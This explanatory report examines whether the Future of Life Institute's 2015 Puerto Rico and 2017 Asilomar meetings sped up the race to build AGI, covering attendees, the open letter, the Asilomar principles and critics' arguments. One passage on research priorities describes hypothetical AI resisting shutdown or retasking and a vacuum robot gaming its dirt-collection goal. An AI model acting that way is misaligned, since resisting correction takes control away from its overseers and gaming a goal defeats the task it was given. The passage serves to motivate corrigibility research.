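# Whether the AI Safety Meetings of 2015 to 2017 Accelerated the Race to Build AGI

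## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings and who attended them

In January 2015 and again in January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded in 2014, brought leading builders of artificial intelligence together with people who worried about where it was heading. The first meeting, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, produced an open letter and a research agenda. The second, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, produced a list of 23 principles. In December 2015, a group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI, which became a main rival of Google's AI company DeepMind. Critics say the meetings helped to start or speed up a race among such companies. Defenders say the meetings created the relationships and norms behind later promises about safety. Both arguments rely on facts about who attended and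 what the organisers wanted from them.

### AGI and the fear of a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. According to an old argument, the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because a machine as good as people at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved machine could do the same again. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide public in his book *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Hardly anyone was then working on AI alignment, the task of making such systems do what their makers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research group in Berkeley, recalled in MIRI's *An Astounding Year*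 (2015) that fewer than five people had been working on it full-time.

A separate worry was how the builders would behave. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which was assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. Every team therefore had a strong reason to finish first, and to skimp on safety precautions if that saved time. The paper worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. More teams and more enmity between them could both raise the danger of a disaster, especially where taking risks counted for more than skill. The danger could also rise as the teams learned more about each other's capabilities. These results are deduced without data, and they depend heavily on the assumption of an enormous prize for the winner. Still, they gave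 people who feared AGI a reason to pay attention to how many teams there were and how well they got on. Some concluded that AGI is safest if one careful project builds it without close rivals, which this report calls the single-project view.

In 2014 DeepMind looked like the leading candidate to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in London in 2010 with that aim. Google bought it in January 2014, and the founders made independent safety oversight a condition of the sale. By January 2015 Hassabis led Google's general AI efforts, according to his biography in *The Future of AI*, the Future of Life Institute's list of participants for the Puerto Rico meeting.

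### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", from 2 to 5 January 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) records that money and organisational help came from FLI, from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had co-founded. All three founders of DeepMind, then the leading AGI company, sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee, along with Tegmark, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

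The organisers put their aims in writing within days. In *AI Conference*, Galef (2015) described on FLI's behalf an event that brought "leading AI builders from academia and industry to engage with each other" and with experts in economics, law and ethics. The goal was to find research directions that would help "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Three weeks later, Galef (2015) repeated that goal almost word for word in *January 2015 Newsletter*, which also announced a $10 million gift from Musk for safety research. The stated aims included contact among the builders but did not address the pace of their work.

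FLI kept the press out and applied what it called Chatham House rules. The usual rule lets people repeat what they heard if they don't reveal who said it. FLI's version was stricter and barred anyone from sharing a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Most speakers later let FLI post their slides. Hassabis and Musk were exceptions, so the public record is least complete for the two speakers whose words would matter most to the later dispute.

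The programme ran in three-hour blocks, and on both full days the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for "free play" and small discussion groups on the beach. Saturday began with review talks on law, economics, human-level AI (the programme's term for AGI) and the long-term future, and ended with a session on jobs and the economy. Monday morning went to law and ethics. The two sessions that bear on the race both fell on Sunday:

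| Session | Speakers | Named panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Creating human-level AI: how and when? (morning) | Demis Hassabis; Dileep George of the AI company Vicarious; Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
| Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? (afternoon) | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

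In the morning, the speakers discussed whether, when and how anyone would build human-level AI, for example by engineering it directly or copying a human brain in software. The organisers left ethics, and the question of whether such machines would have goals, until four in the afternoon. The later session covered the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion, what people could do beforehand to improve the odds, and whether anyone could contain a superintelligent machine or make it friendly. Legg, a DeepMind founder, sat on that panel with Yudkowsky, who had co-founded MIRI and warned about such machines for years.

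Soares arrived expecting to argue with people who saw no serious risk, but he met a "rapidly-formed consensus" that hard problems lay ahead. By July he was calling the meeting the turning point for the whole subject. MIRI published his account the day before it opened a fundraiser, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful. But the signatures that followed support part of his account, since they show that well-known AI researchers were now willing to put their names to the concern.

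### The open letter and the research priorities

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the letter on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, including those of all three DeepMind founders and both Vicarious founders. The total later passed 8,000. Prominent signatories listed in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include Musk, Stephen Hawking and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in neural networks, also signed, as did Jen-Hsun Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

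The signers recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They assumed that progress would continue and welcomed it because greater intelligence might help to end disease and poverty. They wanted research to focus "not only on making AI more capable" but also on its benefit to society, so work on capability would continue as before alongside this other research.

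Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out that second line in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with input from people who had been in San Juan. For the short term, they wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over, and lawyers to work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They also asked whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons. They gave computer scientists four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification also behaves as people want. Their example of a validity failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt and picks it up again. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system, and control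 means being able to correct a system once it is running.

The long-term part of the agenda considered the same four problems in machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, where control becomes harder. A system that chooses the actions that best complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a new task, because either would stop it from finishing. Russell and his co-authors proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such changes. They did not claim that superintelligence was near, and they quoted an earlier expert panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest expense if the chance of a fire is more than negligible.

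Nobody who signed the letter was asking the labs, the organisations that build leading AI systems, to slow down. Neither document contains a limit on what a lab might build, or a proposal for dealing with competition between labs. Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had already attached to the agenda. The letter would probably have lost many of its signatures from industry if it had included a request for restraint. A slowdown may also have seemed unnecessary because people expected human-level AI to be a long way off. In the week of the letter, CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, published a blog post saying that human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries", and that researchers would need all of that time.

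### Asilomar, January 2017

The second meeting was larger and took place after OpenAI was founded. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a workshop for FLI's research grant recipients on 4 and 5 January, then the main conference, which opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ended at midday on 8 January. Musk, by then co-chair of OpenAI, was a sponsor, along with Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. All three DeepMind founders attended, but they were no longer on the organising committee. The proceedings were covered by a confidentiality promise that FLI called a "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreement. FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, but most speakers agreed, so the formal sessions are far better documented than those in San Juan.

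The program on Saturday 7 January followed the same pattern as the Sunday in Puerto Rico. Hassabis, LeCun (of Facebook) and Ray Kurzweil (of Google) spoke in the morning on creating human-level AI. In the afternoon Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke on superintelligence, and then nine people, including Musk and Hassabis, discussed what would happen if "we succeed in building human-level AGI". Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, joined Legg on a panel about technical safety research. Altman appeared the next morning on a panel about law with Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind thus shared a stage thirteen months after OpenAI's founding, and some participants also talked in private.

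Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who attended as a guest, described the event on his blog Slate Star Codex in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He called it partly a "coming-out party for AI safety research". One well-received talk, about breaking the taboo on the subject, featured a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI safety in secret for fear of his professor, and then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the organisers had placed an afternoon on superintelligence among tamer topics so that sceptics could attend without embarrassment. The result was a shared belief that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

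Participants also discussed the risk of a race to superintelligence. In Alexander's summary, if two teams are equally close and the first to arrive gains a large advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Participants saw a need for national regulation and international cooperation. They also noticed that most of them were American or European and that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

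### The 23 principles

The purpose of the Asilomar meeting was "to discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist", according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Well before the meeting, FLI's staff read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed the list into draft principles. They then surveyed the invited participants and revised the draft based on their answers. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle over lunch and proposed changes, which produced some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the participants on every version and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

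The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The eighteenth, "AI Arms Race", concerns only lethal autonomous weapons. Two others touch on rivalry between labs. The fourth calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among AI developers. Under the twenty-third, superintelligence should serve all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

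The race-avoidance principle, despite its title, allows a team to try to reach AGI first, provided that it keeps to safety standards and works with its rivals on them. The principle leaves open what those standards are, who would check them, and what should happen to a team that breaks them. This is partly because of the voting rule, since a threshold of 90 per cent, in a room that held competing companies, favours sentences to which almost nobody objects. Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex that most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and that it amused him to watch brilliant people debate them, although he heard that the argument grew heated at some tables. Even a supporter could have reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with the nineteenth, which warns against assuming any upper limit on future AI. But he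 told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

The organisers had modest hopes for the list, which they said would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), where they expressed these hopes, also describes "a palpable sense of shared mission" at the meeting. CSER (2017) counted more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January.

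Doubts about the fifth principle appeared on FLI's own website that summer. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) wrote that a race might already be under way and that companies cannot survive without competing. She quoted Musk: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Susan Craw, a professor of AI, expected cooperation to be hard to police. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, who had attended both meetings, attributed corner-cutting to selfishness and argued that racing at the expense of safety makes sense only to someone who expects to collect most of the benefit. His argument leaves out what the 2013 model calls enmity. A team may also hurry because it believes a rival's victory would be a disaster for everyone, and it can then cut corners while believing it is doing the right thing.

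### Who attended

The two records of who attended the Puerto Rico meeting, FLI's list of participants and the caption of its group photograph, differ slightly. The caption names the writer Sam Harris and Tesla's J. B. Straubel, who are not on the list, and omits the investor Luke Nosek and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who are. Norvig and Horvitz, who helped to organise the meeting, appear in neither record. The records agree on the people who matter most here. Both include Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever and Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who later worked at OpenAI. Neither includes Altman, Greg Brockman, Amodei or Google's co-founder Larry Page.

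For Asilomar, Conn published a photograph caption, followed by a list of people who had missed the photograph. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Page are on that list. Hassabis is in neither the caption nor the list, but he gave a talk and sat on two panels. The page does not mention Brockman.

| Person | Role in a lab | Puerto Rico 2015 | Asilomar 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and head of DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
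| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Yes | Yes |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind, later of Inflection AI | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Co-founder of OpenAI, later founder of xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder of OpenAI, later of Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Dileep George | Co-founder of Vicarious | Yes | Yes |
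| Scott Phoenix | Co-founder of Vicarious | Yes | Not listed |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI, later its chief executive | Not listed | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed |
| Dario Amodei | Researcher at OpenAI, later co-founder of Anthropic | Not listed | Yes |
| Jack Clark | On the staff of OpenAI, later co-founder of Anthropic | Not listed | Yes |
| Larry Page | Co-founder of Google, DeepMind's owner | Not listed | Yes |
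| Yann LeCun | Head of Facebook's AI laboratory | Not listed | Yes |

OpenAI was thirteen months old when the Asilomar conference began, so only the Puerto Rico meeting can have contributed to its founding. Of the four OpenAI founders in the table, only Musk and Sutskever were in Puerto Rico. Anything Altman and Brockman took from that meeting came through attendees or the published letter. Altman also had another source for the same ideas in Bostrom's book, and Soares named him in July 2015 as one of the public figures who readily cited it. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and two of its founders, Amodei and Clark, were at Asilomar, but as employees of a lab that was already competing with DeepMind.

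## The charge of acceleration, premise by premise

The strongest case against the meetings begins in San Juan and holds that people who feared a race helped to start one. FLI brought together the founders of DeepMind, a billionaire who could fund a competitor, and researchers who could staff one. Someone who leaves such a meeting convinced that AGI is possible, and that everything depends on who builds it, has a reason to build it first or to stop a person he distrusts from building it alone. Eleven months later, two of the guests, Musk and Sutskever, helped to found OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind with the same goal.

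Hardly anyone makes this whole argument. Most critics target the AI safety movement (the researchers, writers and donors who warn that AGI could be catastrophic) and say little about the two conferences.

### Yudkowsky's charge

The critic closest to the events is Yudkowsky of MIRI. In *Full Transcript* (2023), an interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, he recalled a conference about the risk of an AI disaster that Musk had attended. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people were finally taking notice, but "what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI", which he considered close to the worst possible response. He did not name the conference, but he almost certainly meant the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015, because he dated his disappointment to that year and the meeting's programme put him and Musk in the same session.

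Yudkowsky objected above all to OpenAI's openness. He thinks that any safe way of running a very powerful AI will depend on limits that its makers place on it, and that anyone who gets a copy could remove them. Sharing the technology would then spread the danger without any means of control. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of an online chat, he treated the years left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up when they publish. A researcher can keep a result quiet, announce it, explain the method in a paper, release the code, or release the trained model. Each further step brings more prestige and leaves everyone less time to work on safety. Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to publish less too.

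Yudkowsky's explanation of Musk's motives fits the charge badly. On the podcast he said that Musk's friends had called him a Luddite for worrying about AI, so Musk chose a plan that sounded like openness and progress. He didn't mention distrust of DeepMind or anything that happened in San Juan. He gave no source for the motive, and he was speaking eight years later. On Twitter in 2021, he wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and he complained that Musk had wrecked a spirit of cooperation that was beginning to form. His anger is directed at what Musk did after the San Juan meeting. If the spirit of cooperation still existed when OpenAI launched, the meeting had not ended it and may even have helped it form.

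Yudkowsky also considers rivalry a lesser problem than the technical one, which he called the main obstacle in the 2021 chat. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, he expected somebody else to build a lethal AGI within three months to two years of the first one. On that view, a world without OpenAI would have had more time but still no known way to make AGI safe. People who think alignment is hard but solvable have more reason than Yudkowsky to regret losing that time, because they think researchers could have used it.

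### Critics of the wider movement

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, made a much broader charge in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race than the "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. The evidence is mostly about money and introductions. Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, invested in DeepMind in 2011 and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference held from 2006 to 2012 whose topics included AGI. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked him to back DeepMind, and Thiel offered $1.85 million.

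This is a good example of a conference about AGI helping to start a lab, but it happened more than four years before FLI's first meeting. Torres discusses FLI's founding and its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on labs' largest projects, but mentions neither Puerto Rico nor Asilomar. Torres also quotes a tweet in which Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres concedes that Altman was partly teasing a critic. Even if Altman was entirely serious, the tweet was about Yudkowsky's influence in general.

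Torres concludes that without the doomers there would probably be no AGI race. If that is right, the charge against the meetings is weaker, because blog posts, earlier conferences and Tallinn's money had already done much to start the race by 2014. For the charge to hold, the meetings must have added something these had not, such as personal contact between people who were about to become rivals.

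Some safety researchers also blame their own movement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews in which one of the more common answers about past mistakes was that the movement had supported the leading AGI companies and so encouraged a race. The interviewees did not agree on a list of mistakes, and this one concerns support for companies rather than holding a conference. A commenter on Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* went further and wrote that, "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community "has created the AGI race". But nobody can tell who created the race without considering what would have happened otherwise.

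The newspaper account closest to the charge is *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the New York Times. According to its subheading, the people who feared AI most decided to build it themselves, and distrust then drove the competition. The article opens at Musk's birthday party in California in July 2015, where Larry Page was a guest. Page does not appear in either record of the Puerto Rico meeting. A reader could accept the article's whole account of fear and distrust and still doubt that FLI's conference had much to do with it.

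### The five premises

To reach the meetings themselves, the charge needs five premises:

1. The meetings made AGI seem near and worth building to people who then built it.
2. The meetings created or sharpened distrust among those people.
3. This distrust led to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI made the race earlier, faster or less careful.
5. Without the meetings, this would not have happened, or it would have happened later.

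The San Juan meeting could have led to OpenAI by spreading distrust, or by making AGI sound possible and important enough that a guest went home wanting to build it. The charge can hold even if only one of these happened. But a critic who says that the meetings left the world in more danger must also show that OpenAI made the race worse and that events would have gone differently without the meetings.

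Every link in the story also adds a chance of error, so the whole can be unlikely even if each step sounds plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the last four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

### The order of events

The Asilomar meeting took place thirteen months after OpenAI launched, so it cannot have contributed to OpenAI's founding or to any distrust that led to it. The meeting could only have affected later events, such as OpenAI's growth, its relations with DeepMind, or the decision of some of its staff to leave and found Anthropic.

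Musk later broke with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he created a company on 15 September 2017 as a proposed new structure for the organisation, and walked away when he did not get majority ownership and full control. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to stress his wish for control. The quarrel came eight months after Asilomar, so the meeting could have influenced it, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

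By the same test, the Puerto Rico meeting might have strengthened Musk's fear of AI and his wish to keep an eye on DeepMind, but it cannot have created either. According to *The Control Key*, an extract in TIME from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Hassabis told Musk that AI belonged on his list of threats to civilisation, and Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor the company. This happened before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year or more before Musk went to San Juan.

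Some of the distrust came too late to have caused OpenAI's founding. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman his friendship with Page broke "over OpenAI", and that the key moment was the recruitment of Sutskever, who had been working at Page's company, Google. The two men may have argued about AI before then, but by Musk's account OpenAI caused the final break.

The Puerto Rico meeting came before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, but so did Bostrom's book, Google's purchase of DeepMind and Musk's birthday party. The meeting is one of many possible causes, and a critic needs further evidence that connects it to the decision to found OpenAI.

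### Four kinds of acceleration

"Acceleration" can mean at least four things, and any one of them can happen without the others.

| Kind | What changes | How it could happen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier start | Labs begin to compete sooner | Two labs that would have become rivals in 2018 do so in 2015, then work at the same pace and with the same care |
| More entrants | More labs compete | A new lab repeats the leaders' published work and never gets close enough to worry them |
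| Faster progress | AI systems improve more quickly | A lab without rivals buys a much bigger computer and keeps all its safety tests |
| Less caution | Labs put less effort into safety | Two old rivals quarrel and stop sharing safety findings, though neither works any faster |

Critics who use the same word can therefore be making different accusations. Torres mainly argues that the safety movement started the race. Yudkowsky complains that openness speeds up progress and also lets in more entrants, because people who could never have invented a method can copy it.

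The four kinds can also move in opposite directions. *williamkiely's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hassabis on a ten-year moratorium on AI. He argued that progress would slow, but engineers would keep making better chips and bigger data centres. When the ban ended, a gifted programmer at home might have as much computing power as a whole data centre has today. There would be many more entrants, and Hassabis expected the race between them to be "insane". At present, he said, there are only a few leading actors, and they all know each other.

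Hassabis leads a lab that a moratorium would stop. He also assumes that chips would improve just as quickly even if AI companies stopped buying them, which is doubtful. But his argument shows how slower progress might come with more competitors and less care.

OpenAI could have had mixed effects too. It added an entrant, which can raise the danger in the 2013 race model. But a new lab could spend more on safety than the older ones, or hire people who would otherwise have worked somewhere less careful. Whether OpenAI "accelerated the race" depends on which change one means, and anyone who finds two changes in opposite directions has to decide which matters more.

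### Contribution, necessity and blame

Critics also move easily between three claims about the meetings: that they contributed to the race, that the race would not have happened without them, and that the organisers are to blame for it.

Suppose that two factories on the same river each have a leak on the same night, and all the fish die. Either leak alone would have killed them all, so neither was necessary, but both contributed to the deaths.

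OpenAI may also have had more than one sufficient cause. What Musk heard in San Juan may have been enough to make him back a rival to DeepMind, and his arguments with Page may have been enough without it. The meeting would then have contributed to OpenAI's founding, but OpenAI would have appeared anyway, and the fifth premise would be false. Or the arguments alone might have taken longer to produce a similar lab, until 2017. The meeting would then have brought the founding forward by two years, which is why the fifth premise includes the words "or it would have happened later".

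Which claim matters depends on the purpose. A historian who wants to explain OpenAI needs to know what contributed to it. Someone deciding whether to hold another such meeting should compare what would happen with and without it.

On the usual view, people are to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, could have foreseen it and had a reasonable alternative. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) evidently did not expect OpenAI to do harm. FLI's *The AI Wars* (2015), which appeared within a week of OpenAI's launch, listed the Puerto Rico conference and the new lab among the year's good news for AI safety. The staff expected OpenAI's $1 billion to help leading researchers deal with safety problems as they arose.

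It is less clear whether the organisers should have foreseen the danger. Bostrom, who spoke in San Juan, had helped to write the 2013 model, so the danger of an extra team was already known. But the same model gave a reason to reduce enmity between teams, and a friendly meeting was an obvious way to do it. The organisers could have invited only safety researchers, but they would have lost most of the industry support that made the open letter valuable. Musk and his co-founders also made their own choice to start a lab, and most people would blame the founders of a harmful lab more than those who had invited one or two of them to a conference.

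### What would count as evidence

To show that the meetings spread ambition, a critic needs to find a builder whose plans changed after attending. Messages from early 2015 would be better evidence than later memories, which people tend to revise to fit what has happened since. DeepMind's founders don't qualify, because they had been trying to build AGI since 2010. Musk is a doubtful example too, because he had already invested in a lab, although he may have gone from only wanting to watch one to wanting his own. The premise would look weak if most later founders already had their plans before they attended, or got them from books and colleagues.

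Distrust is harder to trace. Eight years after the Puerto Rico meeting, Anthony Aguirre, who helped to run FLI, told The Edge Singapore that the mood there was positive and collegial. But he was recalling his own organisation's event, and a pleasant atmosphere is weak evidence of what two guests privately thought of each other. A message from Musk or Hassabis written that week would be much stronger evidence, but FLI's confidentiality rule makes such evidence scarce. Evidence that they got on equally badly before and after the meeting would count against the premise.

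The best evidence for the claim that distrust led to OpenAI is what the founders wrote to each other before the launch, such as the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, because they had less reason then to think about how outsiders would judge them. To support the whole charge, however, such messages would have to connect fear of DeepMind with San Juan, since Musk had other occasions to form an opinion of Hassabis and of Google. Signs that the founders mainly wanted something else, such as the freedom to publish or the good opinion of friends that Yudkowsky describes, would count against the charge.

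Each kind of acceleration needs its own evidence. A critic could look for DeepMind plans that changed after December 2015, investors who backed a new lab because OpenAI existed, or safety tests that a lab cut short because a competitor was about to release something. Faster progress alone would be weak evidence, because cheaper chips and better methods would have sped up a single lab too. If DeepMind's budget, schedule and safety work had stayed the same after OpenAI appeared, this premise would be hard to defend, at least for the early years.

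No document can record what would have happened without the meetings, so estimates have to rest on indirect evidence. The critics' case would be stronger if Musk and Sutskever had first met in San Juan, or if OpenAI's founders had dropped similar plans before that meeting and resumed them right after it. Their case would be weaker if people with no connection to either conference were setting up AGI labs at about the same time, or if Altman, who was not in San Juan, would have looked for money and researchers in 2015 anyway.

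## Whether the meetings spread the ambition to build AGI

The first premise is that the meetings spread the ambition to build AGI. DeepMind's founders were already trying to build it when they helped to organise the San Juan meeting, so the premise depends mostly on whether three founders of OpenAI (Musk, Altman and Sutskever) got the ambition from the meetings. Where DeepMind's founders got the idea still matters, because one of them passed it on to Musk.

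### DeepMind's founders

Legg wrote his doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's list of participants. He and Hassabis bonded at a lecture in 2009, the year before they founded DeepMind. They were open about the company's purpose. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis giving a talk in San Francisco in August 2010 on different approaches to building AGI. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky had helped to found.

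Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of AGI projects, also helped DeepMind find funding. Metz and colleagues report that all three founders had some connection to him, and that he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told them he had spent a year preparing for that meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his investment fund became DeepMind's first major investors, with £1.4 million (about $2.25 million, rather more than the figure in Salon). Yudkowsky probably did not give the founders their ambition, since Legg, at least, had made superintelligence his academic subject before DeepMind existed.

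DeepMind's founders saw no conflict between fearing AGI and building it. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told the reporters that the aim was never to stop or pause the technology, only to "mitigate the downsides". He said this in about 2023, when he had a long career in AI to defend. The sale of DeepMind is better evidence of what the founders thought before 2015. They demanded independent oversight and a ban on military use. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google. Hassabis also doubted that Mark Zuckerberg saw AI as more important than virtual reality, so safety was not their only reason. Still, they turned down the bigger payout, which suggests that their concern about safety was sincere.

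Nothing they said or did after San Juan suggests that they changed their minds. In December 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute, Legg told a symposium that the safety problem was "both overblown and underemphasized" and that researchers should start on it early. Hassabis held a version of the single-project view. He hoped to gather the best scientists into one team, modeled on the Manhattan Project, so he had little to gain if others at the meeting came to share his enthusiasm and started their own projects. But he did give the first talk in the session on creating human-level AI. If anyone in San Juan passed on an ambition to build AGI, it was most likely DeepMind's founders.

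### Musk

Hassabis had been talking to Musk about AGI since about 2012. The two met at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised, and Hassabis talked his way into a tour of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch there, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them. Musk had not considered that danger and was speechless, according to Metz and colleagues. He invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

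Late in 2013, when Google was about to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to buy it first. According to Isaacson's biography, he and Luke Nosek, a former PayPal colleague, tried to raise the money because Musk did not want Larry Page to control the future of AI. They failed, and Metz and colleagues describe Musk as angry about losing the company, even though he profited from his shares in it.

The failed bid is evidence against the first premise. A year before San Juan, Musk already thought that someone might build AGI, that it could be a catastrophe, and that it mattered a great deal who owned it. He had also gone from wanting to watch a lab to trying to buy one. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It is hard to think of a belief about AGI that the meeting could have added to the ones he already held.

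Buying DeepMind would have given an existing lab a new owner, whereas founding OpenAI added a lab. Musk may have learned in San Juan, where he met researchers with no tie to DeepMind, that he could start one from nothing. But his first act afterwards, within two weeks, was to promise FLI $10 million for safety research. He could easily have afforded a lab as well, so the gift doesn't rule out a secret plan to found one, though it suggests that he left San Juan thinking more about how to make AI safe than about how to build it.

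Musk doesn't trace OpenAI to the San Juan conference either. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission, and Fortune (2026) reported that he attributed the whole story of OpenAI to a single insult from Page. Three months later he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. He also said that the founding of OpenAI and the later departure of Anthropic's founders had unintentionally sped up a race he wanted to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk had an obvious interest in telling a jury that he acted for humanity's sake, but crediting a conference on AI safety would have served that interest at least as well as citing an insult. So he had no reason to leave the conference out if he thought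 it had moved him.

### Altman and Bostrom's book

Altman was not in San Juan, and his ambition to build AGI may be older than the meeting. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), and he added that people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. But he was speaking a decade later as the head of the most famous AGI lab. He may misremember, and founders have a motive to say they were early.

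Altman wrote two essays closer to the events, in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that it need not be evil to be dangerous, because a machine pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people depend on. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The book argues that the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to decide humanity's future, and that its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand.

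Altman gave technical reasons for taking this seriously. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. His adviser was excited by brain research suggesting that a single algorithm might account for all intelligence. In a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Altman added that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had done better than he expected. His examples were captioning photographs of complicated scenes and beating people at video games using only the screen image. DeepMind had built the video-game system, and a demonstration of it had caught Page's interest before Google bought the company. Altman still thought superhuman machines were probably decades away.

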